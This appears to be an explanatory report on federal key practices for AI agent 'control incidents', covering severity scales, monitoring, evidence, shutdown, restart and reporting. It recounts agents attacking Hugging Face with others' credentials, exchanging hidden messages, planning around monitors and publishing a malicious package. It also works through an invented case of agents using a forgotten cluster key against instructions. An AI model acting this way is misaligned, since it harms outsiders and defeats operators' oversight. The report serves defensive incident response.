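Item 2.1 recommends clear indicators, criteria and severity scoring for control incidents and near-misses. An indicator is a sign that something may be wrong, such as an agent scanning a network unrelated to its task. The criteria determine whether the event counts as an incident, a near-miss or neither, and the score determines how strongly the organisation responds.

Security teams already do all this for ordinary incidents, but their categories may not suit agents. Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST in filings that the definitions in federal law and SP 800-61 don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026).

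For now, each organisation has to devise its own severity score. NIST, NSA and CISA list severity scores as future work, even though they say an incident's severity may affect whether some practices apply. Without a shared scale, two companies could have the same kind of incident and only one might consider it serious enough to follow a given practice.

A scale is hard to produce. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* finds that definitions are least developed for loss of control, large-scale manipulation and psychological harm, where people understand the paths to harm less well. It adds that a threshold also fails if the person applying it lacks the necessary data. In the first hour of an incident, an operator often doesn't know how many agents are involved or what they have reached.

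Control incidents are hard to score mainly because they need not harm anyone. A useful score has to weigh the damage so far, how many barriers the agent got through, whether it hid its actions and whether the operator can still stop it. It should also consider what prevented worse harm. An attack that a control blocked is less alarming than one that failed because a volunteer happened to be suspicious, as happened in the UK institute's test.

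Existing scales measure the harm an incident caused. The MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* scores the effects of publicly known incidents from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* describes an automated tool that rates each incident in ten categories of harm, including physical harm, financial loss and privacy infringement. The paper doesn't claim that a given level is equally bad in every category, so a company couldn't use the scores to decide whether a financial incident is worse than a privacy incident. Mythos 5's attempt to slip malicious code into a public project would score low on this scale because no one found any resulting damage.

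A scale in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* is closer to the subject. It has five warning levels, starting at Level 0, which means nobody has observed any sign of loss of control. At Level 1, signs have appeared only in research settings or controlled evaluations. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same sign. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't fit neatly into Level 1 or Level 2, because it began in an evaluation but damaged a real company. The institute's *Q&A* explains that the levels are meant to help policymakers decide when to intervene. They describe the state of the whole field, but an engineer deciding whether to wake a manager needs a rating for one event.

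NIST may also favor measuring harm. In *AI Incident Response Sketching Problem Space*, its slides for the May workshop, NIST planned separate work on AI misuse and malfunction that would focus on harm, particularly to national security and public safety. If that work produces a severity score, the score will need a measure other than harm for an agent that disables its monitoring and then does nothing else.

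Until there is a shared scale, a company could start with a few levels based on what the agent did. For the bug-fixing agent, the lowest level might cover attempts that the controls stopped, such as the blocked download. The middle level would apply if the agent got past a control but stayed inside the company's systems and hid nothing, as when it used the old password. The highest would apply if it reached an outsider, tampered with the logs or was still running somewhere the company couldn't stop it. Serious damage would raise the level. The company can apply these rules within minutes, before it knows the full extent of the harm.

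## Detection, shutdown and restart (practices 3 to 7)

Practices 3 to 7 cover how an operator notices that a running agent has broken a limit, stops it and decides when it is safe to restart. The NSA expects organisations that follow the guidance to be better at recognising, triaging (deciding which alerts need attention first) and containing incidents. The Japanese trade article *米NIST・NSA・CISA、暴走するAIエージェントの事故対応指針を公表* (三村, 2026) covers log preservation, emergency stops and the conditions for restarting.

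The titles of the five practices state the agencies' aims. Established incident response and last summer's failures suggest how an operator could meet those aims. Much of the routine for handling human intruders still applies, but it needs changes because agents act within seconds, run in many copies and rarely behave exactly the same way twice.

### Two earlier guides

Companies can already use two guides. SP 800-61r3, NIST's general guide, covers detection, response and recovery for any kind of computer system. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group whose members include Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, published its *AI Incident Response Framework* in 2025. The framework adapts NIST's approach to AI systems and includes playbooks (prepared sequences of steps) for attacks such as prompt injection and planting false information in an agent's memory.

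The coalition's framework is closer to the Key Practices in technical detail than a general guide is, because it covers things like prompts and tool calls. But its playbooks mainly concern attackers who exploit an AI system, and the Key Practices exclude actions that an attacker directed. A playbook for prompt injection still helps investigators show that an action was uninstructed, because they have to rule out a hidden command in something the agent read.

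### Monitoring for unexpected activity

Practice 3 is "Monitor for Unexpected Activity", which requires some idea of what to expect. Security teams usually base this on past behavior. If an accountant has logged in from the same city every weekday for three years, a login from abroad on a Sunday stands out. An agent has much less relevant history, since its model may be a week old and its next task may have nothing in common with the last one.

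Saul recommends documenting in advance how an AI system fails, what gradual changes in its behaviour look like and where a compromise could pass for normal activity. For an agent, the operator can also list the files, addresses and credentials that the task requires, as under least privilege, and treat the use of anything else as unexpected.

Several kinds of record can reveal a departure from the list:

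- Network records show where an agent connects and how much data it sends.
- Account records show which credentials it uses and whether new accounts or scheduled jobs have appeared.
- Computing records show programs, machines or requests to a model that don't belong to any registered run.
- Tool calls show the commands the agent issued and what came back.
- The agent's written reasoning and its messages to other agents can show what it is about to do.

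SP 800-61r3 treats staff activity and software behaviour as separate things to monitor. An agent is software, but like staff it uses accounts, writes messages and chooses its own methods. If different teams monitor staff and software, somebody has to combine their records.

Somebody also has to compare the runs. One agent saving an odd file is probably not worth investigating, but forty agents saving files in the same odd place may be exchanging messages. Human intruders can also have accomplices, but rarely hundreds who all start work at the same moment.

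Running many agents also produces many false alarms. Suppose 300 agents each take 2,000 actions in a night, and six of the 600,000 actions break a limit. A monitor that catches five of the six and wrongly flags one harmless action in a thousand will produce about 605 alerts, of which five are real. An engineer who has just read 100 false alarms may not read the next alert carefully. The operator can reduce the load by grouping alerts from the same run and ranking them by what the agent could do next. Use of a credential that the agent was never given should rank first.

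Agents can do a lot before a person responds to even a correct alert. If an agent acts every five seconds and an engineer takes 15 minutes to respond, the agent can take 180 actions in the meantime. If all 300 agents are misbehaving, they can take 54,000. Some checks therefore have to happen before an action takes effect. Checking every action this way would slow the agents down and use a lot of computing power, so the operator might hold only the riskiest actions, such as connecting to a new address, and review the rest afterwards.

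### Testing and protecting the monitors

Practice 4, "Validate and Secure Monitors to Improve Operational Integrity", has no close counterpart in CSF 2.0, which covers detection testing under a general outcome about learning from security tests and exercises. The agencies had good reason to make it a separate practice, because a company that wrongly believes its monitors work may run agents it would otherwise have kept offline.

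In the simplest check, the operator compares a list of all runs in progress with a list of monitored runs, and investigates any run missing from the second list. This needs no advanced technology. OpenAI's existing monitors did not cover the evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack, so this check would have flagged it. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) found gaps in the company's internal monitoring, and OpenAI then widened its coverage.

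A second check measures how many violations a monitor catches. Staff can stage harmless violations, such as a login with a dummy password, and count the alerts. They need to stage many to get a precise estimate. If a monitor catches 45 out of 50, its measured rate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 78% to 97%. Some of the staged cases should also be new to the people who built the monitor, because a monitor adjusted after an incident will do well on that incident.

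Staff should also measure the delay in detection. A monitor that catches every violation two hours late is useful for an investigation but not for stopping an agent. Staff should repeat all these tests whenever the agents get a new model. Ordinary detection software also needs testing, but its usual targets, such as known malicious programs, change less from week to week than an AI developer's models do.

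Many monitors for agents are language models, because ordinary software can't judge whether a paragraph of reasoning describes something forbidden. Such a monitor can misinterpret text and may judge the same text differently a second time. It also works partly from text that the agent wrote. Its conclusions are therefore more reliable when the operator checks them against network and login records that the agent didn't help produce.

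To keep agents from interfering with the monitor, the operator should run it on separate machines under separate accounts and give agents no permission to change its settings or logs. The operator can also have the monitor send a regular signal that it is working, and pause the agents if the signal stops. This will sometimes interrupt a run because of a trivial fault, but it prevents agents from continuing unmonitored.

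### What evidence to keep

Practice 5 is "Collect, Retain, and Analyze Evidence". SP 800-61r3 likewise calls for responders to collect incident data and preserve its integrity and provenance, meaning they can show where each record came from and that nobody has altered it. Responders can detect alterations by computing a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file.

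When a person breaks into a computer system, investigators mostly reconstruct what the intruder did from traces left on the machines. An operator investigating its own AI agent can have a nearly complete account of what the agent did, if the operator saved the right records.

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, scaffolding version and settings | Which other runs could behave in the same way |
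| Instructions and everything else the agent read | Whether the operator or an attacker directed the action |
| Tool calls and their results, with times | What the agent did, and in what order |
| Written reasoning and messages between agents | What the agent was apparently trying to do |
| Network and login records from systems the agent couldn't change | Whether the agent's transcript is complete and accurate |
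| Copies of the machine's disk and memory | What the agent left behind |
| Alerts and a log of the responders' own actions | When staff knew about the problem, and which changes they made themselves |

The operator has to save these records at the time because it may not be able to recreate them later. Models usually choose their words partly at random. Even without this randomness, small differences in how processors order their arithmetic can change a word, and one different word early in a task can change what the agent does afterwards. Websites that the agent visited may also have changed. Running the task again can show how often the model misbehaves, but not exactly what it did the first time.

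Keeping the records can be dangerous because a transcript may contain working passwords, private data the agent took from a victim, or attack code. Investigators therefore need a restricted place to store the evidence, and they should replace any exposed password immediately.

It is hard to say how long companies should keep records. Anthropic's case from January came to light only in August, so a company that deleted its transcripts after 90 days would have had no transcripts to examine. Text takes up relatively little space, so a company can reasonably keep transcripts for a year or more. Copies of disks and memory are much larger, so it would make sense for most companies to save them only for runs that trigger an alert, plus a small random sample of other runs.

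### Stopping the agents

Hale summarises the Respond stage as collecting and analysing evidence, "then" shutting down the activity. NIST, NSA and CISA list the practices in that order, but an operator that followed it literally could be studying logs while an agent attacked a hospital. If the operator records everything continuously, most of the evidence already exists when the alert arrives, so collecting it doesn't have to delay the shutdown.

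Switching off the machine destroys the evidence held in its state. Responders can preserve this evidence by pausing the agent, copying the disk and memory, and only then ending the run. A pause is also less disruptive than a termination if the alert turns out to be false. But if an agent is causing harm and the pause doesn't work, responders should end the run and accept the loss of evidence.

Practice 6, "Mitigate and Shut Down Undesired Activity", covers more than the agent's own program. Stopping that program doesn't revoke a password the agent has shared, end a job it has started on another machine or recall a file it has sent to an outsider. Responders have to revoke the credentials, cut the connections and find the jobs, using mechanisms the organisation built in advance. Verma notes that responders can't contain or control what they can't see, so they should also look for activity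 that doesn't appear in any agent's transcript.

The responders also have to decide how many agents to stop. When one agent breaks a limit, its behaviour is evidence about every other copy, because they all run the same model and perhaps have the same task. In a test, where an interruption does relatively little harm, pausing all the copies is usually better.

Security teams sometimes watch a human intruder for a few days before responding, so that they can find every machine the intruder controls. They do this because an intruder who notices them may hide or start destroying data. Waiting makes much less sense for an operator's own agents, because the operator can already read what they have done and the delay gives the agents time to take thousands more actions.

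Defenders face the same time pressure when the agent belongs to someone else. CISA's early December guidance on AI-driven attacks against government agencies and critical infrastructure reportedly calls for faster containment (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*). A victim can block an attacking agent but can't switch it off, so only the operator can stop it from moving on to another target.

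### Conditions for a restart

In SP 800-61r3, recovery largely means restoring what an incident damaged. Staff check that the backups are sound, restore the systems, confirm that they work normally and declare the incident over once it meets set criteria. After a control incident, the operator's systems may be undamaged, and restoring them to their earlier state would also restore the conditions in which the agent broke its limits.

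The title of practice 7 is accordingly "Verify and Strengthen Containment Before Resuming SI Agent Activity". It would be reasonable for an operator to require the following before a restart:

1. Staff have accounted for every copy of the agent, every credential it used and everything it left behind.
2. They know how it got past the limit, have closed that route and have searched for similar weaknesses elsewhere.
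3. The new controls hold in tests where agents try the same thing again.
4. The monitors notice those attempts quickly enough for somebody to act.
5. Someone who isn't responsible for the project's schedule has approved the restart.

The second condition may be the hardest to meet. OpenAI's July repairs, for example, failed within days. When a company closes one route, a human intruder may go after an easier target, but an agent given a task inside the company's own systems will probably keep working on it there.

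For the third condition, engineers can load the saved state from just before the violation into a sealed environment and let the agent continue many times, because an agent may behave well nine times and badly the tenth. If *n* independent attempts produce no failures, the true failure rate *p* could still be as high as about 3/*n*, because the chance of seeing no failures, (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, is still about 5% at that value. After 300 attempts without a failure, a rate of 1% is still plausible, and at that rate a company that runs thousands of agents would expect failures.

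The model may also behave differently in these replays if it recognises a test, and the replays mostly test the route that the agent used last time. The operator can reduce both risks by restarting in steps, beginning with a few closely observed agents. If investigators can't establish the cause, the operator might allow only tasks that need no network connection. Retraining the model could make the behaviour less likely, but it would also make the earlier results less informative, so staff would have to run the replays again.

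### An invented incident from alert to restart

Suppose an AI developer is testing an unreleased model on long programming tasks. At 20:00 on a Friday, the developer starts 300 agents, each told to make a weather simulation run faster. Each agent has its own small virtual machine and is instructed not to use any other computer. The allowlist contains one internal server, where the agents store their results. Nobody has noticed that this server also accepts jobs for the company's main computing cluster, or that an engineer left a key to the cluster in a configuration file on every virtual machine.

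| Time | What staff learn | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 02:14 | A monitor reports that agent 117 has used a key the company didn't issue to it. | Software pauses the agent and calls the on-call engineer. |
| 02:19 | The agent's tool calls show that it found the key and started jobs on the cluster because its own machine was slow. | The engineer declares a probable control incident and calls the response lead. |
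| 02:24 | A search of all the transcripts shows that two other agents have used the key. The monitor hasn't reported them because it is running 20 minutes behind. | The lead pauses all 300 agents. |
| 02:26 | The key still works. | The engineer revokes it and disconnects the cluster from the test network. |
| 02:31 | The three transcripts mention seven jobs, but the cluster's own records show eight. | The team freezes the seven and searches for the eighth. |
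| 02:50 | The eighth turns out to be a job that one of the others started. It had an internet connection and downloaded public weather data. | The team freezes it and asks a colleague to work out whether any outsider needs to know. |
| 03:40 | The team has copied the logs and the contents of the affected machines. | The lead ends the jobs and all 300 runs. |

The decision at 02:24 sacrifices the most work, a night's computing, to deal with three agents. But the other 297 run the same model on the same task and have the same key on their machines, and the lead doesn't know how many of them are about to use it. The monitor's delay makes the decision easier, because a lack of alerts shows only that nothing had gone wrong 20 minutes earlier.

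On Saturday, security staff and AI researchers together search everything the three agents read. They find no hidden commands, so they rule out prompt injection and confirm that this was a control incident. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the key was "presumably provided for this purpose". The researchers note this but don't accept it as an explanation, because the instructions had prohibited using other computers.

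On Sunday they restore agent 117 to its state just after it opened the configuration file and run it from there 200 times, in a sealed copy of the environment with a dummy key. It uses the key in 14 runs, or 7%. The rate on Friday night was three in 300, or 1%. The replay rate is higher because every replay begins with the key already in view. The result shows that the behaviour was not a one-off and that deleting one key will not be enough.

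On Monday the engineers remove the key, move the agents' storage to a server with no link to the cluster, and set the cluster to accept jobs only from named staff. They also change the monitor so that it checks an unfamiliar credential before an agent can use it, and they instruct the agents to report a slow machine and carry on as well as they can.

On Tuesday they run 1,000 replays with the new instructions and deliberately leave the dummy key in place. Agents try to use it 20 times, and the new check blocks every attempt and raises an alert within two seconds. The project manager wants to restart that evening. The response lead points out that the check has faced only 20 attempts, not 1,000, so it could still fail up to about 14% of the time. The engineers write a script that makes 5,000 more attempts overnight with different kinds of credential. Twelve attempts get through, all using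 an old type of key that the check doesn't recognise.

They fix this on Wednesday and repeat the whole test without a failure. They also search for other forgotten keys, find two more and remove both. On Thursday at 10:00 the head of security, who has no stake in the project's deadline, approves a restart with ten agents while an engineer watches. By the evening one agent has reported a slow machine and none has tried to use another computer, so the company runs 50 agents overnight.

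All 300 start again at 20:00 on Friday, a week after the first attempt. The company keeps the saved state of agent 117 and will run the same replays on its next model before that model gets its own machine.

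## Reporting to victims, government and the public (practices 8 to 10)

The last three practices are about telling other people what happened. NIST, NSA and CISA titled them "Coordinate with Affected Parties", "Notify Government" and "Share Information Publicly". "Coordinate" implies that the operator and the victim work together, which makes sense because each has evidence the other lacks.

These practices come last in the document, but an operator can't leave all of them until the end of its response. In its press release, the NSA described organisations that contain incidents "and then report" on them. That order suits a public report, but a victim whose passwords an agent has copied needs to know immediately.

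In *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, Healey (2026) argues that governments should first decide what they will do with a report, because that determines when they need it and what it must contain. The same reasoning works for victims and the public, and it suggests the following arrangement for the three audiences the agencies name.

| | Affected parties | Government | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
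| Purpose | Stop the damage and clean up | Notice patterns across companies | Let other developers find the same weakness |
| Content | Times, accounts, addresses, and files copied or changed | What the agent did, how it got past its limits, who else may be at risk | Cause, failed controls and repairs |
| Timing | Within hours, with updates | A short notice within days, details later | Once victims know and the flaws are fixed |
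| Channel | The victim's security contact, by phone if the matter is urgent | One agreed office or form | A published report |
| Near-misses | Only if an outsider has something to fix | Yes, in batches | Yes, in summary |

A near-miss usually has no victim to coordinate with, and some full control incidents have none either. A near-miss can still reveal a weakness that other companies share, so it is worth reporting to government and the public.

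### Telling the victims

The invented weather-simulation incident had no victim, because the agent's job downloaded only public data. Suppose instead that the job had found a researcher's password online and used it to copy restricted files from a university's archive. The company's first message might read:

> Between 02:21 and 02:50 on Saturday, an AI agent we were testing logged in to your climate archive as "jmoreau" and copied 212 files. We have stopped it. We don't think it changed anything, but we haven't confirmed this. Please disable the account and keep your logs. We have locked the copied files away and won't delete them until you agree. You can check that this message is real by calling the number on our security page.

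The company could send this within an hour, long before it knows why the agent did it, because the university can disable an account without that explanation. The university must know which statements are unconfirmed, or it may skip necessary checks. The phone number matters because an unexpected message that reports a break-in and asks for action on an account looks like a common kind of fraud.

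The university will want the copied files deleted, but investigators on both sides may need them to establish what the agent took. A reasonable compromise is to keep a sealed copy that neither side destroys without the other's agreement, though the university may have promised its data suppliers that nobody else would hold the files.

In September, CISA and the FBI published a guide to a similar problem, for service providers whose systems have gone down. According to *Effective Communications Key to Handling Services Issues* (Hale, 2026), the guide's aim is clear, timely and accurate messages that suit each audience and don't undermine security, law enforcement or containment. For example, an operator can send technical details to the victim's security staff and leave those details out of public statements.

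Finding everyone affected can take longer than writing the message. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used credentials belonging to its users, so those users needed to know too. The publisher of a malicious package, like the one Mythos 5 put on PyPI, doesn't normally know who has downloaded it, so the operator has to reach those people through the library that distributed it.

### Notifying the government

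A victim sees one attack and an operator sees only its own agents, so neither may recognise a problem that several organisations share. For example, agents left messages for one another both at OpenAI and in the UK AI Security Institute's test. Either case might look like an oddity on its own, but an office that received both reports could warn every developer to look for messages between agents.

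CISA already collects reports of cybersecurity incidents and revised its form in November. *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the changes cut duplicate questions and help analysts decide which reports to read first. The form now includes detail based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques intruders use, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026).

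ATT&CK would cover much of what the agents did at Hugging Face, such as logging in with other people's credentials, but not why they were there. For a control incident, analysts would also want to know which model was running, what task it had, which safeguards were off, which limit it broke and whether a monitor detected it. Without those details, they could see that two intrusions used the same technique but not that both followed impossible test questions.

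A company also has to work out which agencies to report to. The federal government uses 13 forms and 10 websites for incident reports, according to its own count, quoted by Healey. Only three of the 22 agencies that require reports accept another agency's form. An AI developer whose agent broke into a bank and a hospital might therefore have to report to several agencies separately. For critical infrastructure, a planned federal rule would also require reports of substantial incidents within 72 hours, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). The rule was still awaiting White House review in November.

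Voluntary notices may not give the government a full picture. According to the Shostack + Friends Blog, a 2021 workshop at Harvard's Belfer Center concluded that companies were unlikely to cooperate fully with investigations of cyber incidents if cooperation was voluntary. Last summer's record is more mixed. Several companies disclosed incidents, and Anthropic searched for its own. But OpenAI's disclosure came after Hugging Face had announced the break-in, and Anthropic's came after OpenAI's. A company is under much less pressure to disclose an incident if the victim never notices it.

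Companies also can't report what they don't notice. According to Johnson, METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that leading developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain models under test, because there is so much data. If several companies use similar monitors that miss the same kinds of incident, the government's figures will omit those incidents.

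### Publishing the lessons

Other developers can use a public report to check their own systems if it is specific enough. For example, if an agent reached the internet through the server that supplied its software packages, every company with such a server can learn from the report where to look. A statement like "Our model behaved unexpectedly and we have improved our safeguards" gives them nothing to check. The report should also include how long the agent went unnoticed and what revealed it, so that other developers can compare those details with their own monitoring.

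But early accounts can be wrong. Anthropic revised its July explanation in September, and anyone who had read only the first version would have fixed their network settings without changing the models. An operator can reduce this risk by first publishing what the records show and explaining it later, and by correcting the original page when the explanation changes.

In slides for NIST's May workshop, Carnegie Mellon University (2026) pointed to aviation, where the industry systematically collects, analyses, investigates and shares information about incidents. According to the slides, AI is harder because a system's behaviour depends closely on its data, its components and the setting in which people use it, and investigators often can't work out the cause from what they can observe. Lessons about containment should therefore carry over to other models better than lessons about motives. An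 open connection is a weakness with any model, but a change to the instructions that stops one model from cheating may not work on the next.

The Belfer workshop was also motivated by learning from incidents, and found that near-miss reports can complement full investigations. This is especially plausible for agents, because blocked attempts probably outnumber escapes, and developers can learn from them which barriers agents test most before one fails. Near-miss counts need careful interpretation, because a company with better monitors will record more near-misses than a careless one.

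### Secrets, lawsuits and attackers

Companies that share information about ordinary cyberattacks leave out many details. INSA, an alliance of intelligence and national security organisations, advises them to omit intellectual property, personal data, financial losses and anything that could identify the company if the information leaked. A bank can follow this advice and still warn others about a fraudulent email.

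Reporting is harder for an AI developer because the cause of a control incident may lie in how it trained the model, which its competitors would like to know. Removing the company's name doesn't help much. Only a few companies could have run hundreds of cooperating agents on an unreleased model, and people in the industry would soon guess which one it was.

Lawyers will also worry that a frank report could become evidence in a lawsuit. A 2015 US act gives companies some protection when they share information about cyber threats. In November, associations of infrastructure operators cited threats from AI when they asked Congress to renew the act for another ten years (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). But the act was written for attacks on computer systems, and a company would be taking a risk if it assumed that the act also covered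 a report of an agent's unauthorised payment.

The Belfer workshop recommended keeping fact-finding separate from finding fault. US aviation law does this to some extent by barring the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. A similar rule for control incidents might make companies more candid. It should not cover the logs and messages that a victim needs to prove its losses, or the victim would have to bear those losses so that others could learn from the incident.

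Some details are dangerous no matter who publishes them. If an agent escaped through an unknown flaw in widely used software, the operator should tell the software's maker and allow time for a repair before describing the flaw in public. Descriptions of monitors need similar care, because a detailed public account of what a monitor misses could help a later model evade detection. OpenAI's agents had read the paper about ExploitGym and planned around a check they expected to face.

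An operator can publish some details of an incident and restrict others with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of markings that security teams use to show how widely information may be shared. TLP:RED restricts information to the individual recipients, TLP:AMBER to their organisations and clients who need it, and TLP:GREEN to a wider community. TLP:CLEAR, the label on the Key Practices, lets anyone pass the information on. The company in the weather example could send the university the account name under RED, give other developers the details of the failed monitor under AMBER, and publish the general cause under CLEAR.

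### Existing voluntary channels

AI companies already have a private channel for some of this. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, described it at NIST's May workshop in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response* (2026). The information falls into three groups:

- flaws in models, such as ways to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards
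- threats from people trying to get at models or tamper with them
- dangerous abilities, such as advanced hacking or help with biological weapons.

None of these groups was obviously made for control incidents. The hacking skill of OpenAI's agents would count as a dangerous ability, but their use of it on Hugging Face without being asked would fit under flaws only if the companies consider a model's readiness to exceed its limits a flaw. The forum could settle this by adding a fourth group for control incidents, using the definition in the practices.

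The forum keeps this exchange apart from formal reports to an authority and plays no part in compulsory reporting. It warned the workshop against schemes in which a company could accidentally trigger a legal duty by sharing a finding. The warning is sensible, because a company facing that risk would have its lawyers read every message first, and an informal tip about a near-miss would arrive late or not at all. The forum also objected to deadlines that leave no time for analysis. A short first notice followed by a fuller report would meet much of that objection.

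A private channel can spread lessons quickly among developers that trust one another, but it can't fulfill all three practices, because victims and independent researchers don't see what developers share there.

OpenAI has gone further in public. On September 16, a month before the Key Practices came out, it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for tracking, investigating and disclosing unintended behaviour by its models. The framework sets out which cases the company will report, how it will decide on disclosure and what each report will contain. OpenAI also released six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. The company was also introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

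The internal process may matter more than any public framework, because an incident can't be reported under a framework if knowledge of it stays within the team that noticed it, as largely happened with the early signs in May.

OpenAI's framework covers different cases from the Key Practices because misalignment concerns a model's behaviour, while a control incident requires an agent to break an operator's limit. A company that reports only one kind will miss some cases of the other. For example, a model that lies to a user in a chat may be misaligned without causing a control incident, and an agent that misreads its instructions and acts outside its task may cause a control incident without any sign of bad aims.

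The framework's main weakness is that OpenAI investigates itself. The Belfer workshop found that investigations by a company, or by outsiders it hires, cannot replace objective, independent ones. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack only partly fixed this problem, because OpenAI had a say in its scope.

### Whether the practices leave victims exposed

In the TechRadar opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (December 3), Parnes (2026) objects that the guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed". Parnes co-founded Mitiga, which helps businesses investigate break-ins to their cloud systems, and so has a commercial interest in victims being better prepared, but the objection still deserves an answer.

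NIST, NSA and CISA wrote the practices mainly for the organisations whose agents cause the incidents, but they also included steps for dealing with victims. Item 2.3 recommends a channel for "information from affected third parties", and practice 8 has operators coordinate with those parties. If an operator did both well, a victim could alert the operator and get help in return.

However, both depend on the operator. The most dangerous time for a victim is before anyone knows whose agent is responsible, as at Hugging Face in July, because neither side can contact the other. Even when an operator finds out, it isn't obliged to contact the victim, because the practices are voluntary.

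NIST's plans leave part of this gap open. In its November bulletin, NIST listed sharing incident information as future work, along with clarifying responsibilities "across model developers, deployers, and users". In the July attack, Hugging Face was an outside party that held something the agents were trying to get, so it fit none of these groups.

Victims have other guidance. On the day Parnes's article appeared, Eddy reported on CISA's new advice to government agencies and critical infrastructure about AI-driven attacks. Such advice can help a victim block an agent, but only the operator can hand over the agent's records. Parnes is therefore right that victims are exposed, but more because the agencies can't compel operators to act than because of anything the practices omit.

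CISA could narrow the gap without new powers. When a victim reports an intrusion that looks automated, CISA could send the times and network addresses to the main AI developers and ask each to search its gateway records. A developer might refuse or find nothing, particularly if its agents had escaped by a route that bypassed the gateway. But a quick search by the right company could have saved Hugging Face several days of guessing.

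### What a victim needs to know

SANS based the nine questions in its self-assessment on a July attack by autonomous agents and on the victim's debrief for other security leaders, who raised about 90 questions. The agents issued roughly 20,000 commands and went from first exploring the systems to a full attack along many routes at once in four days.

For several of the questions, an operator's help would save a victim a lot of time, but not all of the work.

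| What SANS asks | What the operator could supply | What the victim still needs |
|---|---|---|
| How long would it take to produce one timeline you would stand behind? | Every command the agents issued, with times | Its own logs, to check the operator's |
| What has a given service account (one that software uses) done in 90 days, and what can it reach? | A list of the accounts the agents used | A record of each account's permissions and activity |
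| How long would it take to replace every credential? | A list of the credentials the agents saw | A tested way to replace them all |
| Could you prove that nobody tampered with your files? | A list of the changes the agents made | Hashes of the files from before the attack |

The right-hand column matters because the operator's records may be incomplete, or its agents may have falsified them. A victim that replaced only the credentials on the operator's list would risk leaving other compromised credentials in use.

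On the question of tampering, SANS distinguishes between proving that files are intact and finding no evidence that anyone changed them. Hugging Face made the weaker claim in July, when it said it had found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. The difference matters to anyone who downloads a model from the site and runs it. Proof depends on hashes recorded before the attack, which a company can't create afterward.

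The first question on the list is whether anybody would be paged within an hour if a slow attack began at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, and no operator can help with that. According to SANS, alerts went off in the July case, but their severity rating was too low and nobody on call was paged. SANS recommends rules that raise the rating when many small signs add up, and decoy passwords that no honest user would use. An agent that tries everything it finds is likely to trigger a decoy, though a cautious human intruder might avoid it.

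The question about a break-in caused by a supplier's internal test is too narrow, because the AI developer running the test may not be a supplier. OpenAI was Hugging Face's customer, and Anthropic's agents attacked companies that had nothing to do with the test. An organisation should keep security contacts for the large AI developers even if it buys nothing from them.

The organisation can also write its requests in advance. It should ask for the original logs as well as a summary, the location of every copy of its data (including copies in outside accounts), and written confirmation that all the agents have stopped. Its customers may need to change passwords before any of that arrives, so the plan should let staff warn them based on the organisation's own evidence.

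## What NIST, the NSA and CISA each bring to the practices

NIST, the NSA and CISA wrote the practices together but do different jobs, and none of them regulates AI companies.

| | NIST (CAISSI) | NSA (SISC) | CISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department | Commerce | Defense (now also called War) | Homeland Security |
| Main job in AI security | Tests models and writes guidance | Protects national security systems and defence contractors | Coordinates the cyber defence of civilian agencies and critical infrastructure |
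| Whom it can give orders to | Nobody directly | Agencies that run national security systems | Federal civilian agencies |
| What it adds | Knowledge of how models behave | Knowledge of foreign intruders | Contact with likely victims |

The powers in the third row cover government systems. The organisation that has to act in a control incident is usually a private AI developer, and none of the three agencies can order it to stop an agent.

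### NIST's two teams

NIST describes its AI work as research, testing, writing guidelines and standards, and helping organisations apply good practice. Two of its units have worked on AI incidents, including the Information Technology Laboratory, which produces the general guides to incident response, a series that Nelson traces to 1991. NIST published the previous revision of SP 800-61 in 2012 and the current one in 2025. If the next one takes a similar time, companies will need other guidance before then, and a short document labelled version 1.0 is easier to revise.

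The other unit is CAISSI, which began under President Joe Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then CAISSI this autumn. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, leading AI companies voluntarily agreed under Biden to share details of their models with the institute and follow the administration's testing guidelines.

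CAISSI still evaluates advanced models for safety and ability, and it has a role in the administration's framework for testing them before release, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Its staff may therefore know a model before the public does. That would help in a control incident, because the agent involved may be running on an unreleased model.

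### The NSA's security centre

The NSA collects foreign signals intelligence and protects national security systems, which are those that hold classified information or that the military and intelligence agencies depend on for their missions. SISC does this protective work for AI, focusing on those systems and on the companies that supply the military. It is part of the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which offers free resources to defence contractors.

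The NSA's knowledge of foreign intruders can help rule out an attacker, which is necessary because control incidents exclude actions that an attacker directed. If an agent copied files because a foreign intelligence service had hidden a command in a web page, the developer might find the command without knowing who wrote it, while the NSA might recognise whose work it was. The NSA is a less natural place to send a full transcript, which may contain private data that the agent took from ordinary people.

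### CISA's contacts with victims

CISA helps civilian agencies and operators of services such as power, water and hospitals defend their computer systems. It can order federal civilian agencies to fix a flaw, but it normally has to persuade private companies to do so.

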